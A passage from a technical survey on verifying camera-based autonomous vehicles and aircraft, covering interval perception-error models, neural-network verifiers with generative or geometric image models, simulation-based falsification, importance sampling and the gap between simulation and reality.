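| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is close to the average of the all-bright and all-dark figures, but it does not match the risk in either condition. Limiting the operational design domain to bright conditions would reduce the calculated risk by a factor of ten, to 3% in 40 steps, which is still far too high for an aircraft.

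If engineers don't know the order in which conditions will occur, they can look for a restriction on the aircraft's likely states that still holds after every period. If each period that starts under this restriction has a failure probability of at most ε, then the probability of a failure over k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, the bound for ten periods is 9.6%. This bound covers only conditions that engineers have listed and have images for, so a model built from bright and dark images doesn't cover snow.

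When a vehicle moves to a new environment, Peper and colleagues calculate the confidence, 1 − γ, that the original interval model still fits. They start by treating all error rates as equally likely, then update this belief with data from the new environment. For example, suppose that in the original model, estimates in one region are correct with a probability between 80% and 90%. If 43 out of 50 estimates are correct in the new environment, the probability that the true rate is still in that range is 69%. With 430 correct out of 500, it exceeds 99%, and with 35 correct out of 50, it is about 4%. A low value can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there are too few data.

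Peper and colleagues tested this method on a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. With new data from the original environment, the median confidence over all regions was between 65% and 78%. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the measured rate was 100%. When the researchers added a bias large enough to reduce the success rate to about 50% or lower, the confidence fell to zero, which shows that the method detects large changes. They excluded smaller biases because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model, so the experiment does not show whether the method detects small changes.

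Wider intervals in the original model make it more likely to fit a new environment, but they lower the safety it can guarantee. The size of the grid squares has an even stronger effect. In one comparison, the guaranteed success rate was 3.6% with squares 1.0 unit wide and 99.98% with squares 0.5 units wide. A poor result may therefore come from a coarse grid rather than poor perception.

When perception uses images, the method has so far produced strong results only in an easy case. In a standard test problem where a small car must build up speed to climb a hill, Peper and colleagues calculated a success probability of at least 99.91% from each of two starting states. In both, the car was already near the goal and moving at or close to its top speed.

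### Errors that depend on one another

The studies differ in which assumptions they relax:

| Study | Limited data | Variation within a cell | Change of environment | Errors linked over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | allowed for, up to three moves | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Badithela and colleagues | ignored | reduced by 10 m distance bands | ignored | ignored |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | allowed for | allowed for, if the fitted curve is adequate | ignored | ignored |
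| Watson and colleagues | ignored | ignored | allowed for, among listed conditions | partly, as light stays the same for 20 steps |
| Peper and colleagues | allowed for | ignored | tested with new data | ignored |

The last column shows the most serious gap. In these models, each estimate is independent of earlier ones given the true state. Peper and colleagues even draw the environment independently at every step, so fog could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces single estimates with sets of possible states, but the probability of each set still depends only on the current true state.

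Confidence intervals do not solve this problem. Suppose an engineer replaces the 10% miss rate in the earlier braking example with a range of 8% to 12%. If misses are independent, even a 12% miss rate gives a crash probability of only about nine in a trillion. That is about one billionth of the 0.9% calculated earlier for misses that last five frames on average.

The CARLA braking test does not show how much this matters. The full method's ranges contained the measured crash rate, but they may just have happened to be wide enough to cover the effect of linked errors. Assuming independent errors can also make a model too pessimistic. In the crosswalk model, one missed frame can change the car's plan, whereas a real tracker would often fill in the missed detection from earlier frames.

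An engineer could address this problem by adding the previous detection result to the state, as in the two-state detector model described earlier. This doubles the number of states for a detector that reports only "obstacle" or "no obstacle". The 500 approaches in CARLA would supply the consecutive frames that the larger model requires. An obstacle that the detector always misses would still need a separate state with its own probability.

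## Putting the camera and the scene inside the proof

Contracts and error tables describe perception from a sample of its outputs, which can miss a rare error. Programs called neural-network verifiers instead prove statements about every input in a given set. The difficulty is choosing a set of images that relates to the vehicle's position.

### What a network verifier proves on its own

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the general form of such a statement:

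x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∉ Y

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of forbidden outputs. The most common application is robustness to small pixel changes. For one recorded image o, a pixel bound ε and an output tolerance r, the verifier tries to prove that

if |o′ᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, then |h(o′) − h(o)| ≤ r

For a classifier, the second part becomes "the class stays the same".

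Many verifiers pass ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose pixel a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel b between 0.1 and 0.3. One neuron computes a + b, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and a later neuron subtracts a again. The true result is b, but simple interval arithmetic treats a + b and a as unrelated and gives a range of −0.1 to 0.5. This range is sound, because it contains every possible result, but it may be too wide to prove anything. CROWN, the tool used in the Lyapunov study above, keeps each range as a linear formula in the inputs, so a cancels out.

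Even a successful proof of this kind is a component-level guarantee. It does not show that the network was right about the original image, and it hardly covers movement. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 230 on a road of brightness 80, and the car moves just far enough to shift the marking by one pixel. Some pixels along the marking's edges change by 150, so ε would have to be at least 150 to include the new image. But ε = 75 already allows every pixel to be 155, which gives a plain grey image in which no network could locate the lane.

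Proving something about the vehicle requires working out what the camera could see from a given set of vehicle states. Nobody can specify the full range of real images, so researchers replace the camera function g with a model that software can analyse, such as the generative models that *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes. Then h(g(s)) takes a few numbers, such as position and heading, and returns an estimate ŝ. This lets a verifier check a condition such as |ŝ − s| ≤ r, which it could not do from images alone.

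### Training a network to produce the images

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. One part of the network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second part cannot distinguish from the training images. The training set was 10,000 flight simulator images taken along one 200 m stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

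The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two "latent" numbers that account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. The researchers joined it to the taxiing network, which gave them a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The verification then has four steps:

1. Divide position and heading into 128 ranges each, which makes 16,384 cells.
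2. For each cell, find the largest and smallest steering commands over all its states and all latent values.
3. Use those commands to find every cell the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark the cells outside the runway as unsafe, then mark any cell that could lead to a marked one, until nothing changes.

In the model, an aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. A marked cell is inconclusive because the ranges may be too wide. The aircraft stayed on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error was reasonably small. A second calculation showed that an aircraft starting within 10° of the runway direction reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

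All of this holds only for images that the generator can produce. To measure what it leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. Recall here is the share of training images within a chosen distance. A distance of 1 equals turning one pixel from black to white, or changing all 128 pixels by about 9% of full brightness.

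The measure showed that one simplified generator produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have ignored every image with a dash. Good recall is not sufficient, because the taxiing network could still respond differently to two images that are close together. Pixel robustness could solve this if a verifier covered all images within the measured distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues leave that combination to future work. They also computed recall on the training images, so their figures provide little evidence about another runway or another time of day.

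Latent numbers make verification harder because the verifier has to allow for all their possible values at every step. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove them, so that each state produces exactly one image. They also train the generator to reproduce both the image and the controller's action, and give more weight to pixels that affect the action. Their images are greyscale and measure 96 by 96 pixels.

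In one test, a simulated car starts 6 to 8 m behind a stopped vehicle, moving towards it at 6.0 to 6.4 m/s, and must stop within 3.5 m of it without hitting it. For small sets of starting states, the calculated safety margin had an average uncertainty of 0.48 m, compared with 1.83 m for a generator with latent numbers. The choice of verifier mattered just as much. Simple interval arithmetic took 0.13 s per set and left an uncertainty of 1.96 m, while CROWN took 98 s and left 0.23 m. Geng and colleagues used a compromise between the two because covering all the starting states takes thousands of these calculations.

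Removing the latent numbers makes the proof easier, partly because the proof then covers less. The model has only one image per state, so it can't represent the same gap at both noon and dusk. The braking car's path in the model also differed from its path with the simulator's own images by an average of 4.45% of the state range. Geng and colleagues measured that difference but did not bound it, so the proof strictly applies only to the generated images, not even to the simulator's. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) keeps latent variables and uses them to capture changes in the environment.

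### Calculating the image from camera geometry

If the scene is simple enough, engineers can calculate the image from geometry instead of learning it. In a pinhole camera with focal length l, a point x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears at l·x/z on the image plane. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses this geometry to set the weights of a neural network that represents a camera approaching a runway, then joins that network to the landing controller so that existing verifiers can analyse both together. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) handles several objects by bounding how each one's pixels change as it moves, then layering the results into a full image. It tests the method on standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

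In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use the fact that a digital image stays identical if the camera moves so little that every corner of every object remains in the same pixel. The network must then give the same output. They call a set of camera positions that produce the same image an image-invariant region. Their software runs the network once for the region, moves the whole region according to the resulting command, and repeats the process. The network can be any size because the software uses only its output.

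But the regions are tiny. Habeeb and colleagues give the example of a camera with a 35 mm focal length and 1,920 pixels across a 25 mm image plane. At 100 m, one pixel covers 3.7 cm, so a corner crosses into the next pixel at least once every 3.7 cm of sideways movement. With 300 corners at that distance, spread evenly within their pixels, the image changes about every 0.12 mm of movement. The basic method worked in scenes of around 100 triangles. It assumes that the vehicle, a road-following drone, is a point, that its camera always faces the same way, and that the drone moves forward by some minimum distance at every step.

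Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe invariant regions as intractable for complex scenes and replace them with interval images. An interval image stores a range of red, green and blue values for each pixel, wide enough to include every view from a region. A network verifier then finds which directions the drone might choose, and the software follows each one. If a path hits an object, the software splits the starting region to check whether the collision can happen or is an artefact of wide intervals. The method works in scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

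The drawbacks are that the software now needs access to the network's internals and that each interval image is slow to calculate. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, timed the method on images of only 49 by 49 pixels, with camera positions varying by 1 to 3 cm in each direction. One interval image took two to four minutes in a scene with pine trees and 26 to 29 minutes in a more demanding scene.

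### Bounds on photorealistic scenes

Scenes made of coloured triangles don't look much like a real airport. Li, Ji and colleagues therefore use Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft-edged, semi-transparent coloured blobs reconstructed from photographs. A later paper by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), also called *Abstract Rendering*, adds neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network stores the colour and opacity of every point in space. Both methods calculate a range for each pixel as the camera's position or angle varies continuously, by replacing every rendering step with linear upper and lower bounds.

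Some steps need special treatment. To find a pixel's colour, a renderer can start with the furthest point along the line of sight and work forwards, replacing the colour so far with

a·c + (1 − a)·(colour so far)

where c is the new point's colour and a its opacity. In an example with five points whose opacities are uncertain by 0.1, bounding each point's contribution separately gives a brightness of 0.780 to 1.029, which is partly above the maximum possible value of 1. Using the formula directly gives 0.826 to 0.926, close to the 0.831 to 0.922 that random sampling found.

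Thin blobs are also a problem. In one case, an uncertainty of about 1% in a blob's shape grew to 37% when the renderer inverted a matrix. Li, Ji and colleagues reduced this growth by rebuilding the scene with a penalty on thin blobs, so their solution relied partly on making the scene easier to verify.

The methods handle scenes of up to a million blobs, but the images are small and the bounds are still loose. For an airport scene at 160 by 160 pixels, with the camera rolling through 1.5°, the calculation took 27 minutes. The upper and lower bounds on a pixel's colour differed by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.21 when the range was estimated by sampling, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.73.

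Ji and colleagues then passed these images to CROWN to verify three kinds of network: a ResNet image classifier, a detector based on YOLO2, and GateNet, which estimates position. They divided each range of camera positions into small intervals and counted those in which the network was right for every possible image. These are some of the results for splat scenes:

| Task | Camera positions | Intervals correct in sampling | Intervals proved correct | Running time |
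|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an aeroplane | full circle, 40 m away | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Classify a truck | full circle, 4 m away | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Detect an aeroplane | 6 m line | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 hours |
| Estimate position relative to an aeroplane, within 20% | 6 m line | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 hours |

In the first row, sampling found errors in 4% of the intervals. In another 21.5%, sampling found no errors but the proof failed, either because the intervals contain errors that sampling missed or because the bounds are too loose.

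The classifier results needed 62,832 intervals, each about 4 mm long for the aeroplane, to cover one circle at one height. Covering a metre of heights at the same spacing would take 250 circles and about 200 days on the same computer. That would still cover only two of the six dimensions of a vehicle's position and orientation.

These results are also open-loop, and slides by Ji and colleagues label them as such. They show where a network's output is correct but don't establish where a vehicle using it would go, and the paper leaves certifying visual control to future work. The position estimates come closest to what a closed-loop proof needs. A bound on the estimate for every camera position in a range is the conformance condition of a perception contract, here proved for a modelled scene instead of checked on samples. But the contract requires conformance everywhere the vehicle might go,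 and the proof succeeded in less than a quarter of the intervals.

### Modelled images or real ones

| Method | What it proves | For which images | Scale and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel robustness | output of the network stays nearly the same | those within ε of one image | grows with the network |
| Katz and colleagues | aircraft stays on the runway and returns to the centre | those the generator can produce | 128 pixels, 16,384 cells |
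| Geng and colleagues | simulated car stops safely within 2 s | one generated image per state | 9,216 pixels, under a second per set of states |
| *NNLander-VeriF* | aircraft lands as required | an idealised runway | one runway |
| Habeeb and colleagues, invariant regions | drone reaches its target without a collision | exact views of a triangle scene | about 100 triangles, network of any size |
| Habeeb and colleagues, interval images | the same | all views of a triangle scene, and some impossible ones | tens of thousands of edges, minutes per interval image |
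| Ji and colleagues | network output is correct | all views of a reconstructed scene, and some impossible ones | up to a million blobs, 1 to 19 hours per test |

When one of these proofs succeeds, it covers every modelled image, including those nobody would have thought to sample, whereas 7.6% of sampled estimates fell outside the aircraft-landing contract. The proof doesn't cover anything missing from the model. Mitra and colleagues class the environment in the geometric methods as deterministic, which excludes random changes in weather or light. A contract can cover a wet road or a low sun once engineers have labelled images of them, but it covers real images only as far as those labelled images represent them.

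Modelling the scene therefore makes most sense for a place that engineers can survey and that changes little, such as a particular runway. For a car on public roads, the model would need to include every street, vehicle and pedestrian the car might meet.

Even for the runway, someone has to check the model against the real camera. An engineer could photograph the runway from known positions and test whether each photograph falls within the calculated pixel bounds, widened to allow for camera noise. But the photographs are only samples, so this test has the same limits as the conformance tests of perception contracts.

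## Searching for failures in simulation and estimating how often they occur

A simulator can run a vehicle's complete software in scenes too complicated for the proofs described above. Engineers use simulators to find failures, so that developers can repair them, and to estimate how often a vehicle will fail in use. These tasks need different methods. A search for failures deliberately chooses dangerous scenes, so 50 crashes in 100 runs does not mean the vehicle will crash half the time in use. Ten thousand random runs without a crash support a claim about how often the vehicle fails, but they give developers nothing to repair.

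### Simulating sensor data or simulating objects

In sensor-level simulation, the simulator produces camera images or lidar points and the real perception module processes them. This can expose mistakes that nobody thought to look for, but it is slow. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) estimate that a simulation needs about ten times as much computation when it has to create and process images. A network may also respond differently to artificial images than to real ones, which is part of the reality gap between simulation and the road.

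An object-level simulator passes its list of objects to a perception-error model instead of rendering images. The model deletes some objects and shifts others before the planner receives the list. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images are unnecessary if the simulated perception makes errors in the same situations as the real module.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such a model for the perception module of Apollo:

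1. They replayed 1,000 recorded drives from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and matched the objects that the module reported to real ones no more than 10 m away.
2. They divided the car's surroundings into cells by distance, direction and how much of the object was visible.
3. For each cell, they estimated how likely a detected object was to stay detected and how likely a missed one was to stay missed. They also estimated the average and spread of the position errors.
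4. They smoothed the results so that cells with few examples took values close to those of their neighbours.

They then ran Apollo's planner 500 times with each of three sensor set-ups. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with only a camera came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With lidar, alone or combined with camera and radar, it never came that close. The camera set-up detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but made large position errors, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem.

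A perception-error model contains only the errors its builders included. These two models produce no false alarms and cannot represent a network that fails on objects of a certain colour. The model of Piazzoni and colleagues reproduces misses that persist, but it redraws the random part of each position error in every frame. They consider such a model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception module. Checking this properly for a model based on real recordings requires physical tests. Comparing the error statistics is easier but provides weaker evidence.

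### Describing scenes as programs

Engineers also need a way to specify which scenes to simulate. *Scenic* (2020) presents a programming language for this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and constraints on them, and each run generates a new scene.

*VERIFAI* uses Scenic to recreate a crash in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal crash there. A driver turning left hit an autonomous car going straight, after two lanes of stopped traffic hid the vehicles from each other. The Scenic program puts the two cars in their lanes and places a stationary car up to 0.5 m to either side of a chosen spot, with another stationary car 5 to 8 m behind it. By running many variations, the researchers could work out how much warning a roadside system would have to give for the autonomous car to brake in time.

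### Searching with a safety margin

With random sampling, most runs simulate safe scenes. Falsification is an automated search for a scene in which the vehicle breaks its safety requirement. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, so it needs a number that shows how close each run came to failure.

For a braking car, this number can be the smallest gap to the obstacle. The car in the earlier example needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it has a margin of 20 m if it detects the obstacle at 45 m, and 2 m if it detects it at 27 m. Both runs pass, but the second is much closer to failure. Suppose the runs differ only in that the sun is lower in the second. The search program then tries an even lower sun, the car detects the obstacle at 22 m, and the margin is −3 m.

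*VERIFAI* includes several search methods of this kind. One is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the margins found so far and uses it to choose the next scene. In one test, a simulated car had to steer round traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle, with a neural network estimating the distance to the cones. The search could change the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

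*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applies the same toolkit to TaxiNet, with a flight simulator supplying the camera images. The researchers used the failures they found to retrain the network.

### A search on a braking car

There are too many possible images to search directly. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) narrows the search by first finding where a perception error could matter. In its simulation, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. Radar measures the gap within 30 m. Beyond that, the braking system relies on AlexNet, an image classifier, to detect the vehicle.

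1. They simulate all combinations of speed and distance with a classifier that is always right. Any crash here has a cause other than perception.
2. They repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. They keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the faulty one.
4. They test AlexNet alone on images that correspond to these combinations, varying the vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness.
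5. They run the complete simulation with the images that AlexNet gets wrong.

AlexNet tended to miss a vehicle in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. When the simulated car started 40 m away at 25 mph, a dark image of such a vehicle led to a crash with a margin of −24.6 m, meaning the car continued well past the vehicle's position. In another crash, where the car started 56 m away at 31 mph, moving the vehicle to the side of the road changed the margin from −24.4 m to 12.4 m.

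Other misclassifications were harmless. When the car started at 25 mph, 45 m from the obstacle, it stayed at least 7.7 m away despite the error. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle 4.9 m away, but this had no effect because the radar covers that distance.

The crash at 25 mph also suggests a weakness in the braking controller. A car braking at 8 m/s² can stop from that speed in about 8 m, so the radar's 30 m range should have been enough without the classifier.

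### Looking for the most likely failure

A search guided only by the margin may find crashes that would almost never happen, such as one that requires the network to misplace a car by 20 m in every frame. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats this as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred.

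In a typical version, the program's score is the sum of the logarithms of these likelihoods, minus a large penalty if the run ends safely. Adding the logarithms ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the likelihoods, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure gets the highest score.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes testing a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The method found several types of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. The results became part of the system's certification case.

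In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At 50 m, the noise along the road had a standard deviation of 2 m. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, but after training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs.

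Most of these collisions were similar, a problem known as mode collapse. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more likely under the noise model. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

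This experiment did not include a perception network. Warner and colleagues treat the noise as an upper limit, so that a truck with smaller perception errors should be at least as safe. But the noise varies from step to step and partly cancels out, so a lasting error in one direction could be more dangerous, as in the lane-keeping example.

### How many runs a failure rate needs

The earlier formula for random runs without a failure reduces to a simple rule. If each independent run fails with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

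(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is approximately 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 500 (Piazzoni and colleagues, pedestrian and lidar) | 0.6% |
| 2,000 (Warner and colleagues, truck) | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

The truck simulation took about 47 seconds per run. Three million runs would take about four and a half years on one machine, or cost about $47,000 at the cloud-computing price that Warner and colleagues give. That is affordable for one scenario, but an operational design domain contains many scenarios, and generating images for a real perception network would add to the cost.

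*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to road miles. The US death rate for human drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher.

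This calculation ignores what engineers already knew about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to calculate how much driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose the failure probability is either one in 10 million runs or one in 100,000. If engineers initially think the lower value is 50% likely, 300,000 runs without a failure raise that to 95%. If they start at 10%, the same evidence raises it only to 68%. Good evidence from earlier work therefore reduces the testing needed, but the result depends on whether the initial confidence was justified.

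Simulating one long journey can take hours or days. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that divides a long Scenic scenario into shorter ones, simulates them in parallel and combines the results. The method applies to safety requirements that can be checked from one state to the next without the full history.

### Getting a rate from deliberately dangerous runs

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous scenes more often than they occur in reality, then giving each failure less weight. If p(x) is the probability of scene x in actual use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability from N runs is

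(1/N) × the sum, over all runs that fail, of p(x)/q(x)

Suppose one run in 10,000 is foggy, and the car crashes in a tenth of foggy runs but never in clear ones. The true crash probability is then 1 in 100,000. An engineer makes half of 1,000 test runs foggy and observes 50 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the true probability of fog divided by its probability in the tests, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling would need about five million runs for the same precision.

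The estimate is correct on average only if every scene in which the car could crash has some chance of appearing in the test. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a low sun, and the car also crashes in a tenth of those runs. The true crash probability is then 11 in 100,000. If the test never includes a low sun, the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 however many runs the engineer adds.

A sampler that includes such scenes too rarely is almost as misleading. If a low sun has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the test, 999 out of 1,000 such experiments will contain no low-sun crash and give an estimate about 11 times too low. In the remaining one, a single crash with a weight of 100 will raise the estimate to 10%. The average over these experiments is correct, but an engineer normally sees only one of them.

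*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops confidence bounds for weighted estimates from a limited number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, uses the largest possible weight. If that weight is 100 and there are 1,000 runs, the margin of error is greater than 1, and an engineer would see that the estimate is useless. The margin does not account for scenes that the test cannot generate.

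Innes and Ramamoorthy encountered this problem with a simulated car that follows another at 70 km/h and must brake when the car ahead stops. Their error model imitates the errors a YOLO detector makes on real KITTI images. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the car never crashed. They then tried a crude sampler that made the detector miss the car ahead half the time, regardless of the situation. It caused 77 crashes in 100 runs and gave an estimated crash probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With 1,000 runs, the estimate rose to 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

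Both figures are far too low. The crude sampler also caused many misses before braking was necessary, which made almost every crash sequence extremely unlikely. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, a better sampler learned to cause misses mainly when the cars were close together. It produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Even this estimate has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself. More importantly, the error model treats misses in successive frames as independent, given the other car's type, position and visibility. The earlier braking calculation showed that misses lasting several frames can make a crash about a billion times more likely, so 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not a credible crash probability for the real detector.

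### Accelerated testing and real perception

Importance sampling has worked well for simulating dangerous traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time but occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. They trained the network that controls these manoeuvres only on moments when a crash was possible, which removed more than 99% of the time steps.

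On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about one in six million ordinary runs of 400 m and about one in 300 accelerated ones. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. Reaching a set precision took 91,000 accelerated runs instead of 190 million ordinary ones. One version of the training method underestimated the crash rate, so the comparison with ordinary runs was an important check.

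Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after only 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The car's sensors could not have detected the virtual vehicles, so these tests measured how the car responded to traffic, not how well it perceived traffic. The study mainly varied traffic and road layout, and left weather to future work.

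When a real network is in the loop, the image determines its errors, so engineers have to apply the weights to the conditions that produce the image, such as light and position, and must know how often each condition occurs on real roads. The CARLA braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues avoided weighting by using ordinary random runs, and 500 were enough because the car crashed in most of them. Measuring a crash rate of one in a million with the same relative precision would take about a billion runs.

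### Repaired failures and changed conditions

The number of failures a search finds depends on the search method, the effort and the vehicle. If developers find and repair 40 failures, there could be none left or several thousand. The 40 may also be variants of a single fault, as the similar truck collisions suggest.

In random testing, one failure in three million runs gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.6 in a million on the failure rate. If developers repair the fault, they cannot delete that failure from the record and claim a limit of one in a million, because the repaired software has not completed those runs. They need to test it on new random scenes, since they may have adjusted the software to suit the old ones.

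A measured rate also holds only for the mix of scenes in the test. Suppose a car crashes once in 10,000 foggy runs and once in 10 million clear ones. If 1% of runs are foggy, the overall rate is 1.1 in a million. For the same car in a city where 10% are foggy, it is 10 in a million. An engineer who has recorded the results for fog and clear weather separately can calculate the new rate without more simulations, as long as the fog in the new city is similar to the fog in the test.

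## Checking that simulation results hold on real roads and in real air

The failure rates in the previous section describe simulated vehicles. A real vehicle may fail more or less often because its sensor data, brakes, surroundings and computer all differ from their simulated versions. These differences are called the reality gap. If the simulated conditions are too easy, a dangerous vehicle can pass every test. Conditions that are too hard are a less serious problem, but they lead developers to spend time repairing failures that would never happen in reality.

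### Four parts of the gap

The most visible difference between simulation and reality is in the sensor data. Simulated road markings may be too clean, and simulated lidar may lack the stray points that real rain produces.

Vehicle dynamics are how a vehicle responds to commands. A real car's brakes may take longer to act than they do in the model, and a drone has to cope with gusts.

Other road users are harder to model because they react. In the simplest simulations, recorded traffic follows its original path whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recording car did, the car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

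Finally, a simulator can stop its clock while the network processes an image, but on a road the obstacle keeps getting closer. A simulator that leaves out this delay gives the car more room to stop than it would really have.

### Realistic images and equal scores

Making the images look more real does help. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 450 m residential street in Munich, where a neural network steered a full-size Volkswagen from camera images at 20 km/h. The team rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the same network on CARLA's own images and on images rendered from Gaussian splats of the real street. The splats reduced the difference from the real recording by 85% on a standard measure that compares the general appearance of two sets of images.

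The network completed all three runs on the real street and all three with the splat images. With CARLA's images it failed every time, about a fifth of the way along. But with the splat images, the car was outside its driving corridor at 67.3% of the recorded positions, by an average of 0.49 m, whereas the real car never left it. On a street narrowed by parked cars, half a metre can be most of the safety margin. Three runs without a failure are also weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they only rule out failure rates above 63%.

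Equal detection scores can be just as misleading. Suppose a detector finds 80% of obstacles in simulated images at every distance. In real images it finds 95% of obstacles within 25 m and 65% of those between 25 and 50 m, which also averages 80% if each band has the same number of images. The braking car from the earlier examples has to detect the obstacle in at least one of 12 frames before coming within 25 m of it. If misses are independent, the real car is about 800 times as likely as the simulated one to miss the obstacle in all 12. The difference grows if the simulator adds fresh random noise to every frame, because runs of misses then end sooner in simulation than in reality.

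### What researchers compare

In October 2026, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap for road vehicles, which they selected from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap and the other 56 only measure it. A study can appear in several rows of this table:

| What the study measures | Studies |
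|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception outputs | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| No reported measure | 23 |

Comparisons of driving behaviour are almost as common as comparisons of perception, but few studies connect the two. Only 61 use at least two of the four kinds of measure, and three use all four. A study that compares only images cannot show whether the differences change the car's path. If it compares only paths, it cannot show what caused them to differ. Timing receives very little attention. The reviewers found only two methods for reducing the gap between simulation and reality that model computing delays.

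### One small car, four kinds of test

An experiment from September 2025 does connect perception with behaviour. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small-scale car round indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in four ways:

- In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data were simulated.
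- With the vehicle in the loop, the real car moved round the track but received simulated sensor data for its current position.
- In mixed reality, the real car received its own sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted.
- In the real test, everything was physical.

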